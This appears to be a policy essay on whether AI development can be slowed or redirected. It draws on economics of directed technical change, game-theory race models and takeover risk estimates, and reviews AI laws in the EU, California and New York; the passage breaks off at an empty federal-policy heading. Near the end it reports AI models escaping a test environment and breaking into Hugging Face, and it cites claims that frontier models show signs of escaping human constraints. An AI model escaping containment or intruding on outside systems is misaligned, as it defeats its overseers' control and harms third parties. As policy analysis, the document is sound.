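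This reply seems right about developing AI, but it is less convincing about using it. A technology that helps nearly every industry will have defenders in nearly all of them, whereas very few European voters lost anything they were used to when modified maize stayed out of their fields.

A more serious difficulty is that each generation of AI models earns money that helps pay for the next. By contrast, a project to build a nuclear-powered aircraft has usually sold nothing after ten years, so cancelling it leaves no customers to protest and no revenue to fund another attempt. Maas concedes that past restraint was easier where development was long, the payoff was uncertain and nothing could be sold before the end. It also helped if a single institution controlled the technology or if the public disliked it. He finds these conditions absent or weaker in AI, and thinks AI lacks many of the features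 that made coordinated bans on weapons possible. He concludes only that we should be less pessimistic about restraint than people usually are.

Korzekwa adds that inspectors can recognise a half-built reactor much more easily than a training run, and that two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, so a rule that prevents most of them removes most of the danger. If a single AI system could do catastrophic damage everywhere, a rule as effective as those on nuclear power would not be enough. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence permanently, but less so for rules that aim to gain time or make each new model safer.

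Heninger is more hopeful, arguing that when rules stifle research in its leading centre, the work doesn't usually move elsewhere, because such centres are hard to rebuild. American rules seem to have slowed nuclear research worldwide, and countries that build reactors today still use designs from before 1970. The effect will probably be weaker for AI, since Chinese laboratories are already close behind the American ones.

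### How prices and rules redirect invention

It is easier to change the direction of a technology than to stop it, because companies can keep making money. Economists study this under the name of directed technical change. The basic idea is that companies put their research where they expect the most profit, so a tax, a subsidy or a ban that changes what will sell also changes what they invent. A company choosing between two projects might calculate for each one:

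expected profit = chance of success × profit from success − cost of research

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carmaker can try to improve either its petrol engine or its battery, and that either project costs 20 million dollars. The engine project has a 50 percent chance of earning 100 million, and the battery project a 30 percent chance of earning 120 million. A fuel tax then makes electric cars more attractive, so a better engine would earn only 80 million and a better battery 180 million. After some years of battery research, the company's chance of success with batteries has risen to 50 percent, and the government abolishes the tax.

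| | Engine project | Battery project |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 30 million | 16 million |
| With the tax | 20 million | 34 million |
| After the tax ends | 30 million | 40 million |

The company continues with batteries even after the tax has gone. Economists call this path dependence. Because of it, a temporary policy can have a permanent effect, and redirecting a field gets more expensive the longer companies have been building up knowledge in the old direction.

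Good evidence for this comes from carmakers. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) sorts patents from 80 countries over several decades into "dirty" ones, for internal combustion engines, and "clean" ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles. Carmakers face different fuel prices because they sell in different countries, so the paper could compare how their research responded. A 10 percent higher fuel price, including tax, was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and about 6 percent fewer dirty ones. Companies that already had more clean inventions also went on to produce more of them.

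Patents are an imperfect measure because many never lead to a product. But the effect is large for a policy that bans nothing, and it works in both directions.

Competition can also help redirect technology. A later study by Aghion and others covered 8,562 car-sector firms that patented in 42 countries between 1998 and 2012. Firms whose customers cared more about the environment were more likely to innovate in clean technology, especially where they faced more competition. Realistic increases in environmental concern and competition together could do as much for green innovation as a major rise in fuel prices. Competition therefore pushes companies towards whatever buyers and rules reward, which need not be the most harmful product.

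Bans led manufacturers to replace chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases they used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. DuPont, the largest producer, began looking for substitutes but gave up around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. It started again in 1986 as an international agreement came closer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it into a phase-out, and within about a decade rich countries had almost stopped producing CFCs.

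The history of CFCs weakens the objection that restraint works only where a substitute exists. No good substitute existed in 1980, and DuPont had little reason to develop one until it expected a ban. Drago makes a similar argument about renewable energy, which could not compete with fossil fuels until governments had subsidised it for years. But chemists in 1980 had a fair idea of which molecules to try, while it is much less clear what would substitute for a frontier model. Systems built for a single task could replace it in some uses, such as predicting protein shapes, but nobody knows how much of its value they could provide.

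### AI that assists workers or replaces them

Some economists want to use the same tools to influence how AI affects jobs. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology raises most people's wages only if it makes workers more productive or creates new tasks for them. They especially criticize automation that replaces workers while barely raising productivity, such as self-checkout machines.

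Acemoglu and Johnson argue that American taxes encourage automation, because the government takes more than 25 percent of what employers spend on labour and less than 5 percent of what they spend on equipment and software. For example, a worker who takes home 75,000 dollars might cost the employer 100,000 with tax, while software that does the same work might cost 90,000 to make and run, or about 95,000 with tax. The employer saves 5,000 dollars by automating, even though without tax the software would cost 15,000 more than the worker. Acemoglu and Johnson would bring the two tax rates closer together and subsidise technology that complements workers.

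Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, work out which innovations are desirable from the workers' point of view. They consider whether the technology complements labour, how well paid the affected workers are, and how much of the cost of the goods goes to labour. A 2020 version of the paper gave intelligent assistants that make people more productive as an example of a labour-friendly innovation.

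In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, steering may mean passing over the most productive technology. If a government could cheaply and fully compensate everyone who lost a job, it would do better to let companies choose the most productive technology and then share out the gains. Steering is therefore worth more where the safety net works badly. As AI improves and labour becomes less valuable, steering at first helps more. Beyond a certain point it helps less and less, because there is too little demand for labour left to protect, and redistribution becomes the better policy. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore recommend steering AI in the short term while building new systems for the long term.

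Barnett and colleagues call the choice between assisting and replacing workers a false one. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They argue that because tools that assist people always require a person, companies that automate fully will outcompete those that don't in the long run.

Drago answers that people will pay well for tools that keep them employable, and that such tools can compete as long as AI has weaknesses a person can make up for. That may be true in many jobs for some years. But if AI can eventually do a whole job better and more cheaply, the vacuum cleaner argument seems hard to rebut, and Korinek and Stiglitz's model leads to largely the same conclusion about that stage.

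A more immediate practical difficulty is that the same AI model can assist a programmer in the morning and do the whole task alone in the afternoon, whereas a petrol engine can't turn into a battery. Claude's role in Anthropic's own research grew so quickly in 2026 that a policy subsidising "assistants" in February might have been subsidising replacements by August. Steering how employers use AI, for example through taxes on labour and software, would probably be more effective than asking developers for models that can only assist.

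### Can governments know enough to choose?

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that governments cannot forecast technology reliably enough to steer it, and that early laws have hidden harms, such as biased enforcement and the capture of regulators by the industries they supervise. It recommends leaving new technologies to the courts, which can adapt general principles to disputes as they arise.

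CFCs show how hard it is to foresee a technology's harms. Companies introduced them around 1930 as a safe alternative to refrigerants that were toxic or flammable, and nobody suspected that they damaged the ozone layer for more than forty years. After the Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs, many of the gases that replaced them turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too. Still, the ozone layer is recovering, and leaving CFCs to the courts would have been much worse, because a court would have had to connect one person's skin cancer to one company's spray cans. Courts also act mostly after someone has been harmed, so they deal poorly with harm that can't be undone.

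Some policies need much less foresight than others. With a fuel tax, the government doesn't have to guess whether batteries, hybrids or hydrogen will win, because it taxes the fuel and lets carmakers work out how to avoid the tax. Making taxes on labour and software more equal would be similar, since officials wouldn't have to decide which products help workers. Subsidies for "worker-friendly" AI would require that decision, and companies would have a strong incentive to claim that their products qualify.

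The fuel tax also works because petrol is easy to measure. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much of a person's job an AI system has taken over, and even Anthropic's index of its own automation depends on Claude's judgement.

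## Does competition make a slowdown impossible?

DuPont resumed developing CFC substitutes once it expected a treaty that would also bind its competitors. A company or country that slows AI development on its own has no assurance that its competitors will do the same. So even if nearly everyone building frontier models would like to go more slowly, perhaps it is too risky for any of them to slow down first.

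At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, according to *Racing to Ruin* (2026) by the economists Fudenberg and Koh. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that AI company employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition also wrote that no laboratory could slow down alone.

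The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A government can end a race among its own companies by passing a law that binds all of them, so competition between American companies is a reason to regulate them. The objection that competition makes a slowdown impossible is strongest for the race between the United States and China, because no government has authority over both.

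### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose that two countries each choose whether to pause or race. The table gives an invented score for the country making the choice:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

If its rival pauses, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. So each country races, whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 2 when they could have had 3 by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty alone doesn't help, because each country would do better to break it whether or not the other kept it.

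Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took a similar view in 2024 when he called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him but disputes the scores that make the race a prisoner's dilemma. A 4 for racing alone makes sense for a new market or an ordinary weapon, but it is too high for a technology that may well ruin the country that gets it first.

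### When racing is dangerous for the racer

Suppose that a country racing alone causes a disaster with probability p, and that a disaster gives both countries a payoff of 0. The average payoff from racing alone is then 4(1 − p). If p is 10 percent, this is 3.6, which is still more than the 3 from pausing together. If p is 25 percent, the two payoffs are equal. Above 25 percent, a country that expects its rival to pause does better by pausing too.

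The temptation to cheat has now gone, but each country still has reason to fear the other. If racing together is as risky as racing alone, then against a racing rival a country gets 2(1 − p) by racing and only 1 − p by pausing. So each country wants to do whatever the other does, and the problem is one of trust. Let q be the chance that the rival will pause. Pausing pays 3q + (1 − p)(1 − q), and racing pays 4(1 − p)q + 2(1 − p)(1 − q). Pausing is the better choice if

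q > (1 − p)/3p

| Chance of disaster (p) | Confidence in the rival needed to pause (q) |
|---|---|
| 25% | 100% |
| 30% | 78% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 11% |

(If each racer ran a separate risk of p, pausing would pay even against a racing rival once p passed 50 percent.)

Estimates of the real risk fall on both sides of the 25 percent line. Gan collects several in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The median estimate in surveys of AI researchers is 5 to 10 percent. One group of forecasters gave 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses 75 percent for development at full speed. At the researchers' medians, the countries in the table would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

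But the risk above which the temptation to race alone disappears depends heavily on the scores. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If racing alone is worth 3.2 instead of 4, the threshold is about 6 percent. The score of 0 for a disaster also favors racing, because it makes human extinction only one point worse than losing the race. If a disaster scores −100 and racing alone is still worth 4, the threshold falls to about 1 percent. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. If they consider losing the race as bad as a disaster, then at p = 40 percent the confidence they need that the rival will also pause rises from 50 to 67 percent.

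### Why beliefs about the risk matter

Governments can act only on their estimates of p. Suppose the true risk is 40 percent and American officials know it, but Chinese officials put it at 10 percent. China then races no matter what the United States does. If the Americans realise this, they race too, because pausing alone is worse for them than if both countries race. The same thing happens if Chinese officials agree about the risk but the Americans wrongly think they don't. Two governments that both overestimated a small risk, however, could easily keep a pause going.

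*Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, by the economist Mattias Polborn (2025), models players who compete by pushing an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold. Crossing it would threaten them all. In the model, whether a level of activity can last depends only on the most reckless player. If AI development is like this, further alarming the more worried side achieves little. Evidence has to convince the less worried side, which may well suspect a trick if the evidence comes from its rival.

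*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. A racer that gets there first has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe from losing control. Both states race if they think the catastrophe would do little harm compared with the benefit of winning, and both pause if they think it would do enough harm. In between, they may face a trust game like the one above, or a lopsided case in which the leader would rather pause but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

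The lopsided case is the worrying one for the United States, which is ahead. More encouragingly, pausing gets easier if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if states are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, and cite open letters and opinion polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. These are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

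### Should rivals know how close the race is?

In the best-known model of an AI race, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), rivals are less safe when they know more about each other. The model has n teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to the others, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

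When nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is xse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is x/n. The two balance at

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety, if this formula gives more than 1. The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. They give these chances of disaster:

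| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because teams can see when the race is close. If all capabilities are public, the leader has to cut its safety until the runner-up stops trying to overtake, which happens when the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e. With e = 1, a team that leads by 0.3 has a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70 percent of the time. A team that doesn't know the race is close has no reason to cut safety that far. The last row is an exception. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own, though complete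 ignorance is still the safest.

This result concerns what teams know about capabilities, and it depends on each team choosing its safety level only once, so no team can respond to a rival's slowdown by slowing down too. It is therefore a reason for caution about publishing benchmark scores in a tight race, but a weak argument against having inspectors confirm that a rival has paused.

The ability to respond to cheating makes a large difference even in the original prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two countries play it every year, each pauses as long as the other does, and both race forever once either cheats. A country that cheats gains 1 point in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 point in every later year (2 instead of 3). It ends up no better off if it values each year's points at least half as much as the previous year's. The calculation fails if one year of cheating wins the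 race for good, and people who fear a sudden leap to superintelligence think it might.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study how quickly rivals must be able to respond to each other. In their model, two firms advance until they choose to stop for good, and further progress risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. At some point the extra profit no longer justifies the risk. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both always stop by that point. But if there is a long enough delay before they find out, a firm that stops loses ground while its rival continues to endanger them both. Each may then keep racing until disaster strikes because it expects the other to do the same.

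However, faster news about whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, each firm puts the odds that its rival would ever stop at 9 to 100. The firms can still agree to stop on the same date if news takes more than about 2.3 periods on average to arrive. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each firm prefers to wait and check that the other has really stopped, so the agreement fails. If news arrives faster than that, a firm does better to stop first and rely on a sensible rival to follow. An agreement with mediocre monitoring might therefore be less stable than one with hardly any, although the example assumes a very dangerous technology, with disaster likely within a period or two.

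In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster threatens only when the best model is ahead of safety research. The outcome depends on how the danger compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a slowdown that keeps pace with safety research.
- Between this and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last.
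- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and racing whatever happens cannot.

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If it moves at nine-tenths of that speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make firms hold back.

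In one example, the danger is 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Two firms that are level would each earn about 16 percent more by pacing than by racing. But a leader whose rival never slows down gets 0.340 per unit of its current profit if it slows down and 0.345 if it races, and this small difference is enough to keep the race going.

Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model. The longer a company can hide a new AI model before deploying it, the further ahead it can get before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if this delay is short, which is a good argument for giving outsiders access to companies' internal AI models.

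Both papers assume that the firms know how dangerous the technology is and agree about it, but in reality they don't. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that safety research advances at the same rate regardless of how much anyone spends on it. The assumption that a disaster costs the firms only their profits works against pacing, because executives who also cared about their own lives would slow down sooner.

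### Does it help to have fewer competitors?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, a firm that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first but has less to put into making it safe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and disaster becomes more likely when AGI arrives.

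When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. They do so "because other firms are racing," Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work. A disaster would hit a firm whether or not it had raced. Suppose, using invented numbers, that whoever builds AGI, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster in which every firm loses 10, and that otherwise the winner gains 1. The winner can then expect 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 on average, compared with −2 for a loser. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let another firm do so. This may explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep investing.

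Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical level. With few firms, extra resources can go towards safety, so limiting compute could make AGI less safe. A regulator would have to know which case applied, and nobody does. The economists also suggest a cautious public AI project, or a company that credibly commits to moving slowly, since its competitors should then slow down too.

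Mergers might also reduce the danger, but the evidence is mixed. In Polborn's earlier model, extra players make everyone less reckless, and most of the danger comes from having at least two. Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams usually increase the danger but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Merging companies would also concentrate power and profits, and critics already suspect that the current proposals would mainly protect incumbents. The safest conclusion is that two competitors, such as the United States and China, are enough for a dangerous race.

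Gan's race model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives an idea of how much competition could matter. If full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a racing laboratory accepts a month's delay only if this cuts the danger by at least 8.3 percent. Under a common rule for all laboratories, a cut of about 0.25 percent would be enough to justify the delay. At that level of risk, racing makes catastrophe 69 percentage points more likely than coordination does. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the difference shrinks to 21 points. Racing makes catastrophe much more likely in both cases, but how much more depends mostly on the risk at full speed, which forecasters have guessed.

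### How far behind is China?

A country that is well ahead doesn't face quite the choice in the table, because it can slow down for a while and speed up again if its rival gets close. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead in capabilities at about four to eight months. In a January 2026 comparison of benchmark results, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

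The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted AI development, China would take about a year to catch up. This would be longer than the US lead because China would have fewer American models and algorithms to copy.

A rough calculation shows how much the United States could slow down before losing its lead. Suppose the lead is six months and China would move at half its present speed if the United States stopped. That gives the estimate of a year for China to catch up. If China's slowdown is proportional to America's, then with the United States at half speed, China would move at three-quarters of its present speed and catch up in two years. Either way, the United States could put off about twelve months' worth of progress before China drew level.

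The lead may be larger or smaller than this. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, which it considers the most important ingredient of frontier models. But the AI Futures Project doubts that American companies could keep a determined state from stealing their models. If China could steal a superhuman model soon after an American company trained it, racing to build one would gain the United States very little. Slowing down while improving security might lengthen the lead when it mattered most.

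It is much less clear how much a year would improve safety. In one example, the AI Futures Project supposes that if the United States alone slowed development, it could cut the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent and still stay ahead. Gan is more hopeful in a scenario where the leading laboratory spends the year on safety research, then resumes development while using its extra chips for more safety work. In that scenario, the risk falls to 8 percent if safety research is about 70 percent as productive as Gan's central assumption.

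These estimates aren't independent, because Gan takes the 75 percent and the year's delay from the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan's scenario leaves out how the rival would react. Even if the optimistic figures are right, a year's lead is a reason to slow down temporarily, but it doesn't replace an agreement, which the AI Futures Project thinks could provide years or even decades of extra time.

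### What the United States and China have agreed

When Ferguson wrote in June 2026, there was little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. The two governments have since started talking but have not announced any limit on how fast or how far either may develop AI.

After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no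 such commitment in the written statements released after the talks.

If Bessent is right, the agreement goes further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither would slow any training runs, but an incident channel has some value in a trust game, because a government that can ask about a suspicious event has less reason to assume the worst.

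### Would China race on?

China's stated ambitions suggest that competition would make a slowdown impossible. In 2017 its State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. More recently, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, cites this as evidence that a moratorium by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage.

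Chinese officials also have good reason to distrust American proposals. Anthropic's leaders call both for slower development and for keeping advanced chips from China. Officials in Beijing could easily see a freeze at today's capabilities as a way to make the American lead permanent.

Other Chinese sources suggest that China may accept limits on AI. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. That month, China's economic planning agency also promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according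 to the Chinese news site ifeng.

Warnings are easy to issue, and a country that is behind in AI benefits if its warnings persuade the leading country to slow down. Still, the Chinese Communist Party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials, so the essay is probably more than a message to Washington. The party has also worked hard to keep control of the army, the internet and China's largest companies, so it has an obvious reason to fear AI that nobody controls.

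The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American slowdown for the sake of its own safety. That is possible, but China's response seems more likely to depend on the terms. A freeze would keep China behind, while a ceiling on capability somewhat above today's frontier would let it catch up. China therefore has more to gain from a ceiling and the United States has more to lose, so American negotiators would have to decide how much of their lead to give up for safety.

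### The comparison with missile caps

Amodei compares limits on AI to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Those treaties made a potential war less destructive but left each side able to deter the other. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thinks the most feasible agreement with China would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A shared requirement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei argues that slowing from extremely fast to fairly fast would weaken each country's strategic position only slightly and could make everyone much safer.

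The treaties do show that rivals can agree to limits without trusting each other. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an agreement in 1972 that froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles. Each side checked the other with its own satellites. In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles and to allow on-site inspections.

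But a country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from another hundred missiles, so the two sides didn't give up much by accepting a cap. AI may never reach a point where further progress matters so little, especially if better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. The Soviet Union had also nearly caught up in launchers by the time the talks began, whereas China is still behind in AI.

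The 1972 SALT agreement limited weapons that satellites could count. It did not restrict the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites couldn't count, so the United States and the Soviet Union fitted several to each missile and their arsenals continued to grow. A cap on AI chips would have the same weakness, because it wouldn't limit improvements in algorithms.

Restraint is easier with AI than with nuclear weapons in one respect, because a model that escapes control could harm its owner first, whereas a missile in its silo threatens the other side. Each country therefore has some reason to be careful even if its rival isn't, and to want its rival to be careful too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyzes the two countries with the kind of game theory that strategists developed for nuclear weapons, but the payoffs need not be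 the same for AI.

Time is a more serious problem. Negotiators took two and a half years to reach the 1972 agreement. If the United States paused and China needed only a year to catch up, it would do so well before talks of that length ended. By the rough calculation above, if the United States instead slowed to about 60 percent of full speed, China would need the full two and a half years to catch up.

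## What have laws and pauses done to AI development so far?

No treaty limits how fast anyone may develop AI. But by the end of 2026 the European Union and several American states had passed laws on general-purpose models, the US government had held back some releases, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped or postponed some of their own training. Such measures can change what developers disclose, when they release products, and how fast frontier models improve. Most of the laws aim only at disclosure, so continued progress in frontier models doesn't mean the laws failed, and the laws don't prove that governments control the pace of that progress.

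| Measure | Start | What developers must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Document their models and summarise the training data; for models with systemic risk, also test them, reduce risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (from August 2026) |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days | 1 million dollars per violation |
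| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | 1 million dollars, or 3 million for repeat violations |
| US executive order | June 2026 | Nothing, but they may submit models for review before release | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Nothing, but signatories promise internal controls and outside audits | None |

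### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to write technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what they need to know, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which regulators presume based on the amount of compute used to train it, the developer must also protect its weights from theft, report serious incidents to the European Commission, and test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.

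In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice explaining how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the risks of each such model when they release it, which gives the regulator more information than it had before. The public learns less, because companies have to publish at most a summary of those reports, and the summary of training data covers the main datasets and the most heavily used websites without listing individual works.

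These duties do not limit how quickly companies can develop the most advanced models. A company may train as large a model as it likes if it documents the risks and takes steps to reduce them. The Act also applies to models that developers put on the European market, so it has little effect on models that a company keeps for its own research. It is too early to judge enforcement, because the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, and models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

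The EU has postponed another part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. Most of those rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and moved the start to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the start moved by a year to 2 August 2028.

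There was a practical case for the delay because the technical standards that companies needed were late. But companies that had ignored the original deadline ended up better off than those that had spent money to meet it, which gives companies little reason to prepare early for the new one. The amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and it added a ban on apps that make fake nude pictures of people.

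### Late launches in Europe

Critics of European regulation often point to AI products that arrived late or with features missing. Several well-known products did:

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay | Legal reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Data protection |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | None |
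| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition law |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Nearly 3 months | None specific |

All five reached Europe before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, so those duties can't have delayed them directly. Companies also have a motive to blame a law they want weakened. Apple was fighting the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, when it cited that law as its reason for holding back features.

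OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day, 7 August 2025, five days after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. This is only weak evidence that the Act causes no delay, because it is a single launch and the Commission could not yet impose fines.

Data protection law has had a clearer effect. In March 2023 the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. It restored the service after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. A regulator using existing law could therefore get a leading AI product taken off a national market and changed. Neither the order nor the late launches slowed the development of the most advanced models, though, because the developers had already trained the models affected and kept training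 new ones.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 instead requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophe here means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and may not punish employees who report dangers.

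Most leading companies already published such frameworks voluntarily, but under SB 53 a company can now be fined for breaking its own published rules. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI denied it. A year earlier the accusation would have concerned only a broken promise and not a possible violation of state law. There is no sign that SB 53 has delayed a release or slowed training, and its drafters did not design it to do either.

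New York's legislature also passed a bill, the RAISE Act, that would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the Act close to California's law. So two state legislatures voted for a power to stop dangerous releases, and both governors kept it from becoming law. Because the Act doesn't start until January 2027, any effect so far can only have come from companies preparing for it.

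Anthropic supported both laws, along with a similar one in Illinois, SB 315. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a stricter law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would provide evidence for better-targeted laws later.

Something like this did happen in 2026, though the laws may deserve little of the credit. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident did more than any law to make people in the industry call for slower development. But the story would probably have come out even without OpenAI's disclosure, because Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself and reported it to the police before OpenAI connected it to its tests (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,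 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

### US federal policy

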